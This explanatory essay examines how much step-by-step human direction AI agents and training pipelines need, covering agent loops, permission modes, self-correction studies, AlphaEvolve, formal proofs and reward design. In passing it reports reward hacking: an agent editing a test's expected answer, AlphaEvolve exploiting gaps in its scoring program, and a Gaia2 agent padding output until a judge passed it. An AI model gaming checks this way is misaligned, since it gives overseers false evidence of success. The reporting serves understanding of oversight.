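# How much step-by-step human direction AI systems need, and when letting them act alone hands over control

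## What does it mean to direct an AI system step by step?

Directing an AI system step by step means that a person chooses or approves each action before the system takes it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and then cooks the dish works this way, since the chatbot only produces text and the cook does everything else. But many AI systems now search the web, edit files, run programs and send messages themselves. They check the results and continue, sometimes taking hundreds of actions between one human instruction and the next.

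### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and each token has its own number. The model learns from examples how to pick the next token, instead of following rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the standard account of how it learns. A model consists of layers of simple processing units, and every connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

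In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model. One method is reinforcement learning, in which each output receives a numerical score, called a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can come from people judging answers or from an automatic check, such as a test of whether a piece of code works.

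Using a model after training is called inference. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, so if a file turns out to be missing halfway through a job, the model can adjust only because that information is now in its input text. Feedback during use therefore changes the next attempt but, unlike feedback during training, doesn't change the model itself for everyone who uses it later.

An agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions, though the term has no settled definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies emphasize different things: OpenAI stresses the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and its use of tools. How agents work is less disputed. The model only writes text, but some of that text is a tool call, which names a tool and what to do with it.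 Ordinary software around the model, called the harness or scaffolding, then carries out the instruction.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the whole text to the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

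A model can take in only so much text at once. When a long job exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the history with a shorter version. In Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost this way, as the company warns in *How Claude Code works*. A person who gives all the direction at the start therefore can't assume the model still has all of it at the end.

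### The five parts of a loop

Programmers write tests, small programs that run part of a larger one and compare the result with the right answer. Suppose an online shop's program has a function that applies discounts. A test runs it on a price of 200 with a 10 percent discount. The result should be 180, but the function returns 190 because it subtracts 10 instead of 10 percent. The programmer tells an agent to fix the failing test.

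Anthropic breaks such a request into six steps: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. If the first edit is also wrong, and works out the ten percent without subtracting it, the function returns 20 and the test fails again. The new error goes back into the model's text, and a second edit makes the function return 180. The test then passes, and the agent reports that it has finished.

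This is a loop in which a system produces something, a check follows, and the next attempt uses the result of the check. A person can take on any of the loop's five parts.

| Part | In the repair | A person holds it when | A machine holds it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the discount test pass | the programmer types the request | a scheduled job looks for failing tests and starts a repair for each |
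| Generator | Produces the edit | the programmer writes the fix and the agent only reviews it | the agent writes the fix |
| Evaluator | Compares 190 with 180 | someone opens the shop's checkout page and looks at the price | the test, or a second model, gives the verdict |
| Correction | Gets from the wrong 20 to a new edit | the programmer points out the missing subtraction | the agent works from the error message |
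| Stopping rule | Ends the work once the test passes | the programmer calls it finished | a passing test, or a limit of twenty attempts, ends it |

The last two columns are less separate than they look. A person probably wrote the test, so the automatic verdict reflects that person's judgement when they wrote it. The programmer wants correct prices, which is a broader goal than the one they typed. An agent could also make the test pass by changing the expected answer from 180 to 190.

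The phrase "without human direction" could mean that nobody approved the commands, that nobody checked the result, or that nobody asked for the work. Product designers already treat these as separate choices. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of Claude Code, sorts loops by whether the user hands off the check, the stopping condition, the prompt, or the trigger (the event that starts the loop). Generating the work isn't on the list, presumably because the agent already does that in all of these loops.

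The /goal command in Claude Code divides the work of directing an agent between a person and software. The user states a condition, such as that all the tests in a certain folder pass. According to Anthropic's documentation, a second, smaller model reads the conversation after each of the agent's turns and returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. It adds a short reason, which guides the agent's next turn if the condition is not yet met. The person therefore sets the goal, while software evaluates the work, guides corrections and determines when to stop. The second model can't run the tests or open the files, so its verdict is based only on what has appeared in the conversation. For this reason, Anthropic advises users to say how the agent should prove success and what must not change, such as any other test file.

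Setting a goal in this way doesn't change the agent's permissions. A programmer can therefore approve every command while a model decides when the job is done, or approve no commands and still judge every result. Neither programmer is well described as simply "in charge" or "not in charge" of the work.

### One repair, run three ways

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes settings that let Claude Code users choose how often the agent must ask for permission. The discount repair comes out the same under each setting, but the person's role in it changes.

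**Approving every command.** In Manual mode, the software stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If searching and reading need no permission, the programmer answers five requests during the repair, for three test runs and two edits. A programmer who spots the missing subtraction in the first edit can refuse it before it takes effect. The agent still chooses what to propose, so approval gives the programmer only a veto. Choosing each action oneself is also step-by-step direction, but it takes much more thought.

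**Approving only the plan.** In Plan mode, the agent explores the program and writes a proposal, normally without changing the source code until the user accepts it. Here the plan might be to correct the arithmetic in the discount function, leave the test alone and rerun everything. The programmer accepts it and chooses to let the edits go ahead without further questions. By accepting the plan, the programmer decides whether the fault lies in the function or the test, which they were never asked directly in the five separate requests. But a plan doesn't include the mistakes made in carrying it out, so when the first edit fails, the agent corrects it alone. People do seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of plans and only 3 percent of single permission requests, although single commands may also deserve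 refusal less often.

The programmer can also type the request, do something else, and read only the finished edit. Claude Code's auto mode allows this, and in current versions interactive sessions start in that mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. Instead of a person, a second model called the classifier reviews most actions before they run and blocks the ones it rates as risky.

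In this repair, the programmer gives up little control by working the third way, because the harness copies each file before the agent edits it and the programmer can restore the old version. Review afterward can replace approval beforehand only as far as someone can still undo what the agent did, and the copies don't cover databases, outside services or the release of a program to its users. If the task had included putting the new code on the live site, customers could have paid a wrong price before anyone reviewed the code.

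### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People often describe human control of an AI system by saying that the human is in, on or out of the loop. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report, gave an early definition of these terms for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and fire only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both while supervised by an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without any human input.

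The terms also apply to other systems. A person in the loop must act before the system proceeds, and a person on the loop watches and can intervene. A person out of the loop does neither. If the person does nothing, the system waits when they are in the loop and goes ahead when they are on it.

These positions are relative to a particular decision, so a company that says there is "a human in the loop" tells people little unless it specifies which decision it means. The same person can also hold several positions in turn. A programmer in Manual mode is in the loop for each command. A programmer who approves a plan is in the loop once, then on the loop if they stay to watch and out of it if they don't. A programmer who reads only the result is out of the loop while the agent works, but is in it again if a human must approve the edit before it is added to the shop's program.

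Being on the loop also comes in degrees, because the power to intervene is useful only to a person who is watching, understands what is going on and has time to react. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. It classed C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells, as automatic rather than fully autonomous, but reported doubts about the human supervision there too. The robotics expert Peter Singer wrote that C-RAM's operator has about half a second to override the machine, and that few are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgement. The user of a programming agent has no such deadline and can press a key to interrupt it at any point, but can't do so while away from the computer.

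### Capability, agency and autonomy

A better AI system does not necessarily work alone more. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes between capability, agency and autonomy. Capability is how well a system performs its tasks. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, though for software "intention" means only some impetus to act. An agent with few tools has little agency. Autonomy is the extent to which a system's designers mean it to operate without its user's involvement.

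Their example of high autonomy with low agency is an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It does sums all day in the background of an application with nobody supervising, but it can do very little else. The discount repair also shows that autonomy is separate from capability and agency, because all three runs used the same model and tools and differed only in autonomy. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to consult its user before every action.

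In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as a capacity rather than a matter of design. They define it as the ability to act without external direction or control, which includes working out and executing a series of actions without step-by-step guidance. Capacity does matter, since permission to work alone is of little use to an agent that can't work out the steps of a task. But the design sense better fits the question of how much direction a system should have, because that is something people can set. In Claude Code, for example, the user can change the setting in the middle of a job.

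In the design sense, a system's level of autonomy doesn't show whether people have kept the control that matters. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. By their definition, an agent that must consult another agent before every step has low autonomy, even if no person is involved. High autonomy, meanwhile, doesn't have to mean a loss of important control. A calculator works without step-by-step direction, and few people would want to do its arithmetic themselves.

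### Three scales

The five parts recur at three scales: a task, a training run and a research programme. The repair is a loop at the task scale, and its correction changes one program. In a training run, the model is the generator, the source of the reward is the evaluator, and the correction adjusts the weights. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, which is the stopping rule. In a research programme, the goal may be a better model, and someone or something proposes experiments, measures the outcome, chooses what to try next and decides when the model is ready. A person can keep or hand over each part at each scale, but mistakes have wider effects at the larger scales. A bad edit to the discount function affects one shop, whereas a bad reward can affect every task the finished model does.

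## How does a system check and correct its own work, and when does that fail?

A system that corrects its work in a loop uses feedback from a check to make each new attempt. The feedback may be the model's own assessment of its draft, an error message from a test, a numerical score or the output of a proof checker. The type of feedback largely determines how long the system can usefully work alone.

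### Criticising and rewriting a draft

The simplest loop uses the same model for every step. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) asked a model for an answer, asked the same model for feedback on it, and then asked for a new version that used the feedback. All earlier drafts and comments stayed in the model's input. The loop ended when the feedback contained no further suggested changes, or after four rounds. In one example, the first draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and that the formula N(N+1)/2 gives the same sum, and the second draft used the formula.

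With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the share of programs that the system sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. Evaluators preferred the refined versions of chat replies about three times as often as the first drafts. But on school mathematics problems, the score rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 percent.

The difference came from the feedback. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the mathematics problems wrong, yet it gave 94 percent of its answers the feedback "everything looks good". When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain grew to more than 5 points. So the models could often correct an error but couldn't tell that there was one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) reaches the same conclusion.

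Specific feedback also helped more than general feedback. On a task of rewriting negative reviews as positive ones and vice versa, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Most of the benefit came early. On the task of making programs run faster, the average score across three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round and by less than 2 points over the next two rounds combined.

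### When a second look makes things worse

A round of correction can repair a wrong draft, but it can also spoil a right one. Let a be the chance that the draft is right. If the draft is wrong, the evaluator flags it with chance d, and revision then repairs it with chance r. If the draft is right, the evaluator flags it anyway with chance f, and revision then spoils it with chance s. The round repairs a share (1−a)dr of all drafts and spoils a share afs, so it helps only if

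(1−a)dr > afs.

Suppose d, r and s are all 0.5, so the evaluator catches half of the errors and revision succeeds or does damage half of the time.

| Right drafts (a) | False alarms (f) | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 5 points | 8 points | −3 points |
| 80% | 5% | 5 points | 2 points | +3 points |
| 95% | 5% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points | −1.1 points |

In the last two rows, the same evaluator helps a weaker generator and harms a stronger one, because better drafts leave fewer errors to fix and more right answers that could be wrongly changed. Checking breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 12.5 percent when 80 percent of drafts are right, but at only 2.6 percent when 95 percent are.

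In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models of the time became less accurate when asked to review their answers and answer again without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8 percent to 38.1 after one round, because the wrong options often looked relevant and the request to reconsider pushed the model towards a different one.

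Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction on the same kinds of problems. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimenters using the known right answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was correct. In the formula, this sets f to zero, so a round can't do any harm. GPT-4 rose to 97.5 percent in their own test with the same help, but this method requires already having the answers that the model is meant to find.

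Using several copies of a model didn't solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers over two rounds, producing nine responses in all, reached 83.0 percent accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers raised that to 88.2 percent.

These results describe models that nobody had trained to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested one of Google's Gemini models on competition mathematics. Before the model was trained to correct itself, its second attempt fixed wrong answers on 4.6 percent of the problems and replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8 percent, so accuracy fell from 52.6 to 41.4 percent.

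Training the model on examples of successful corrections mostly taught it to leave its answers alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar result, because a good first answer left unchanged earns as much reward as a real correction. The researchers therefore designed a two-stage method called SCoRe. The first stage rewards good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to what the original model would have written, so the model has errors to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a matching penalty for the reverse.

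After this training, the second attempt fixed wrong answers on 5.8 percent of the problems and spoiled correct ones on only 1.4 percent, raising accuracy from 60.0 percent on the first attempt to 64.4 percent on the second. Most of the change from before the training came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The model received no outside feedback while it answered the test problems, but its training had relied on known right answers.

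### How errors add up over a long job

Small differences in the quality of a check matter more as a job gets longer. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99 percent of the time and a single failure ruins the job, the chance of finishing correctly is 37 percent (0.99 to the 100th power). If a check catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand still fails, and the chance rises to 90 percent.

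This assumes the check never spoils a correct step. If it spoils one correct step in a hundred, the chance falls to 33 percent, slightly lower than with no check.

The calculation treats errors as independent, which they often aren't. A later step can expose an earlier mistake, such as when a program won't run because a file is missing. A mistake can also lead to others. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) found that agents in a simulated household often failed because they acted as if they were holding an object they had never picked up, and then carried out a long series of actions that couldn't work.

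### Learning from failures and tests

Reflexion is a loop that adds a memory of past failures. In one task, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from the first desk, went to the second desk and tried twice to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. After the attempt failed, the model wrote a short lesson that the lamp was on the first desk and the agent should go there first. The next attempt, which started with this lesson in the model's input, succeeded.

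The evaluator in these tasks could be a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. With this rule and a memory of the last three lessons, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks over repeated attempts. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses the same loop and remembers at most three lessons. The method doesn't suit every task. On a simulated shopping site, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful.

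On programming tasks, the agent wrote its own tests, ran them and wrote a lesson about any failure. Removing parts of this loop, in trials with GPT-4 on 50 hard problems, showed which ones mattered. A single attempt solved 60 percent. Writing lessons without running tests lowered this to 52 percent, because the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked and kept making harmful edits. Running tests alone left it at 60 percent. Doing both raised it to 68 percent, so the lessons helped only when the agent also had test results.

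Tests can also be wrong, especially if the system being tested wrote them. On one set of Python problems, 1.4 percent of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were incorrect, and the loop raised accuracy from 80 to 91 percent. On another set, the figure was 16.3 percent, and accuracy fell from 80 to 77 percent. A false pass does more harm than a false failure because it ends the loop, whereas after a false failure the agent can still notice that the test is wrong.

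Even a correct test covers only the cases its author thought of. The discount test from the online shop requires a price of 200 to become 180. A function that subtracts 20 from every price would pass, but would charge 30 instead of 45 for an item that costs 50. A second test with a different price would catch this mistake, but no finite list of examples covers every price and discount.

### Evolving many candidates against a score

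The loops so far work on one draft at a time. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, introduced, keeps a whole population of programs. A person supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and a function that gives any candidate a score. The system then repeats four steps:

1. It picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them, with their scores, into a language model's text.
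2. The language model proposes a change to one of them.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program, often on easy cases first so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
4. The new program and its score go into the database.

A bad rewrite does little damage in this loop because it doesn't replace the program it came from. As long as programs are scored correctly, good ones are kept, and the search can make progress even if most of the language model's rewrites are bad.

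AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known result about 75 percent of the time and beat it about 20 percent of the time. By May 2026 its uses included designing chips, correcting errors in DNA sequencing and training Google's own models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that, in work on electricity grids, the system raised the share of cases in which a planning model found a workable solution from 14 percent to over 88 percent.

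The method needs a score that a computer can calculate, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. The score must also match what the person wants, because the search will find whatever scores well. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and saw what they called a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems required a condition to hold everywhere, such as a function never falling below zero, but the scoring program tested it only at separate points, so the system could exploit the gaps between them.

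Designing the score is thus a large part of the work left to people. The specialists in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to state at the start. In one geometry problem, expert knowledge also strongly affected the result, even though nobody directed the individual steps. AlphaEvolve did poorly until Georgiev and colleagues told it how small a solution was possible. It then found several solutions of that size, though they hadn't explained how to reach it.

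### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes a few seconds. Recognising a good answer can be easier than producing one, a difference researchers call the generation-verification gap. A system that repeatedly generates and evaluates answers can use this gap to turn many poor attempts into a good result. Where the gap is small or missing, the evaluator makes the same mistakes as the generator, and further rounds add little.

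Checking a mathematical proof written in ordinary language isn't automatically easier for a model than writing one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that models often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. The paper's own proof generator tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found the errors.

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. But a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while reporting a flaw that doesn't exist. To prevent this, they trained another model to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Finally, they trained the model that writes the proofs to assess its own work, with 76 percent of its reward depending on the proof and 24 percent on the honesty and accuracy of the assessment.

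On the hardest problems, the finished system started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the criticisms to rewrite the best ones. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts confirmed the result.

Repeating a check can catch flaws that a single check would probably miss, if the checks' errors are independent. A check that catches a given flaw only 10 percent of the time would almost certainly catch it at least once in 64 tries. False alarms also accumulate, so with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a perfect proof would fail at least one of the 64 checks 96 percent of the time. If the same model runs every check, all of them may miss the same flaw.

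**Formal proofs.** A proof checker removes most of this uncertainty. Lean is a programming language in which a person or a model can write a proof as code. A small part of it, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, this differs from one AI model marking another's work because the kernel applies fixed rules, whereas a language model works statistically. Programmers have also written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

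In 2025, Georgiev and colleagues could turn one of AlphaEvolve's discoveries into a Lean proof automatically, but only because the proof was fairly elementary. They had to check the harder proofs by hand. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and written the whole result in Lean.

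On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Claude, the company's AI model. The Lean community certified it the next day, after running it through several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. A generator that made one serious error per million lines would have made about 17 in a proof this long, so the proof is worth having only because the check covers every step.

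The kernel can't check whether the statement in the code is the one that mathematicians care about. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the statement matched the Riemann hypothesis as it appears in Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics. According to the article, Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. A person therefore chose the goal and the general direction, a model produced most of the argument, and software checked the result.

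Being certain that a proof is correct is also different from understanding it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge calling the code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the argument. This lack of understanding matters little for establishing whether the hypothesis is true, but it matters more to mathematicians who want to use the ideas elsewhere.

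Programs fall between written and formal proofs in how well they can be checked. Running a program gives evidence from outside the model and exposes some mistakes at once. But tests examine only samples of a program's behaviour, while a formal proof covers every case of its statement. Engineers can prove properties of software in Lean too, but they must first specify exactly what it should do, and "correct prices" is easier to specify than "a checkout page that customers find clear".

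**Open-ended judgement.** There may be no outside fact that settles whether an essay, a business plan or a reply to an upset customer is good. A loop can still improve such work, and Self-Refine's largest gains came on tasks of this kind, but the loop's evaluator can only estimate what people would prefer. When Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge on three such tasks, it agreed with human preferences 68 to 82 percent of the time.

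An AI agent can also learn to exploit an AI judge's errors. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a test of AI agents, an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code until the judge wrongly passed it. More rounds against a judge like this can raise the score without improving the work. The score alone doesn't show whether the work improved, so someone has to compare a sample of the results with what they wanted.

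## How much human judgement is left in training?

A large reinforcement learning run produces millions of answers that each need a reward, which is more than people can read. Developers collect a limited number of human judgements and build an evaluator that extends them to the remaining answers. The ratio of machine to human judgements roughly measures how much of the judging developers have automated, but it is a poor guide to how much influence people keep.

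### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people comparing answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

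OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It takes in a request and an answer and gives the answer a number, r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A gets 2 and B gets 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is 73 percent. Equal numbers give 50 percent, and a lead of 3 for A gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce −log P, where P is the predicted chance of the choice the person made. In the first case, −log P is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a choice that the model rated less likely changes its weights more.

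The language model then answers requests, and the reward model's scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Apart from a term that preserves the model's ability to predict ordinary text, training raises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the request and y is the answer. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and before reinforcement learning began it would have given it with probability π₀(y|x). The second part is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without it, the model could learn to give answers that score well without being good, because the reward model is imperfect.

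Suppose the model in training gives answers A and B with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The reward is 1.00 for A and 1.05 for B. The starting model would have given A 1 time in 1,000 and B 1 time in a million. With OpenAI's β of 0.02, the penalty is 0.09 for A and 0.23 for B. Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves 0.91 for A and 0.82 for B, so training favours A even though the reward model scored B higher.

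The contractors labelled nothing in this last stage. Instead, the reward model scored 256,000 answers, about eight for every ranking a person had made. Yet after this training, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors agreed with each other only 72.6 percent of the time. Reward models did nearly as well, correctly predicting 69.6 percent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they hadn't been trained on. The researchers told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The finished model reflects the preferences of a few dozen contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

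### Replacing labels with written principles

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes a two-phase training method that keeps human labels for helpfulness but replaces human labels for harm with a model's judgements. A short list of principles, which the paper calls a constitution, guides those judgements.

**Critique and revision.** The first phase begins with a model trained only to be helpful, which often goes along with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then told to criticise its answer using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the idea. After four rounds of critique and revision for each request,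 the researchers trained a fresh model on the revised answers.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful. For large models, leaving out the critique made no noticeable difference. This kind of self-correction is easier than correcting mathematical mistakes, because a model can make an answer milder without finding an exact error.

In the second phase, the newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model receives both answers and a principle from another set of 16. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probabilities that the feedback model assigns to the two answers become the preference labels. The researchers then fit a reward model to these labels and train the language model to score higher on it, as they would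 with human feedback.

The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, or roughly 11,400 for each of the 16 principles. Another model wrote more than three quarters of the requests. People made 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. This was partly because earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the models trained on their labels learned to dodge sensitive questions. The test also somewhat favoured the new method, because the researchers had by then told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that avoided the subject.

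Replacing labels with principles can make human direction easier to see, because anyone can read 16 principles but nobody can summarise tens of thousands of labels. But the feedback model determines what a principle means in each case, and Bai and colleagues warn that automating these decisions may obscure them. They chose the principles ad hoc for research and thought a wider group of people should rewrite them.

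### Grading by rubric

A rubric is a checklist for one particular question, whereas a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" applies to any request. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. A judge model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the combined weight of those criteria divided by the combined weight of all the criteria for that question.

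Suppose a question about chest pain has four criteria. The answer should advise urgent care (essential, weight 1.0), ask about current medicines (important, 0.7), use plain language (optional, 0.3) and avoid recommending a dangerous remedy (a pitfall, 0.9). An answer that meets every criterion except the one about medicines gets 2.2 out of 2.9, or 0.76. In another version, which generally worked better, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives one overall mark.

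The researchers also tested who needs to write the rubric. The figures below are scores on medical conversations for which physicians wrote the grading criteria.

| Source of the reward in training | Score |
|---|---|
| A mark out of ten, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

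So a model could write rubrics about as useful as the human ones, provided it had a good reference answer to work from. People would then supply that answer instead of grading, although stronger models can write reference answers too. Each time a question comes up, the model being trained makes 16 attempts at it and a machine checks every criterion separately, so one reference answer supports between 112 and 320 machine judgements.

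Rubrics can also supplement exact checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones did better than using either alone.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers can often train a model on mathematics and programming without a judge model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's technical report, describes training R1-Zero with rewards from simple rules. A program checks the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs its code on a set of tests. The model also receives an equally weighted reward for following the required layout.

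The model writes 16 answers to each question, and training compares each answer with the rest of its group:

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The values below assume that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and all answers get the same layout reward.

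| Right answers out of 16 | A for each right answer | A for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect. The model learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong, because no answer's score differs from the average. The method also includes a small penalty for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over the whole run.

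Each training step covered 32 questions and 512 answers, so the rules scored about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek reports that this amounted to 1.6 passes through its questions, which means the rules scored about 26 answers for each known solution.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Nobody gave it worked examples of how to check an answer, yet words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common in its reasoning. The model had still been exposed to human reasoning indirectly, because its pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code.

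People decided what the rules would cover. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, which a check of the final answer doesn't penalise. For R1, the more polished model, annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a model produced more examples in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language, although it slightly lowered performance.

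Other parts of the process that sound like human work were automated. To train a reward model to recognise helpful answers, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers and had an earlier DeepSeek model choose the better one in each pair. The earlier model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to cancel out any bias toward the first or second position.

### Systems that write their own tasks

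R1-Zero still needed questions with known answers. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for these in the reinforcement learning stage by having one model invent programming tasks and solve them.

Each task has a program, an input and the output the program gives for that input. The model is given two of these and has to work out the third, by predicting the output, finding an input that would produce it, or writing a program that fits. Python, a programming language, runs the code and checks the answer, so no person needs to know the solution.

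The model also earns a reward for inventing useful tasks. It attempts each new task several times, and the reward is the share of attempts that fail, or zero if they all fail. A task solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75, and one solved in six earns 0.25. As the model improves, old tasks become too easy to earn much, which pushes it towards harder ones.

Training on these tasks alone raised the average mathematics scores of two models, each with 7 billion weights, by 10.9 and 15.2 points. On mathematics and programming combined, the system scored an average of 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on questions that people had selected.

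No human judges any individual task here, so the ratio of machine verdicts to human ones no longer makes sense. The researchers influence training through its design, by choosing the three kinds of task, the formula for difficulty and Python as the evaluator. They also started from models that had already learned from human text.

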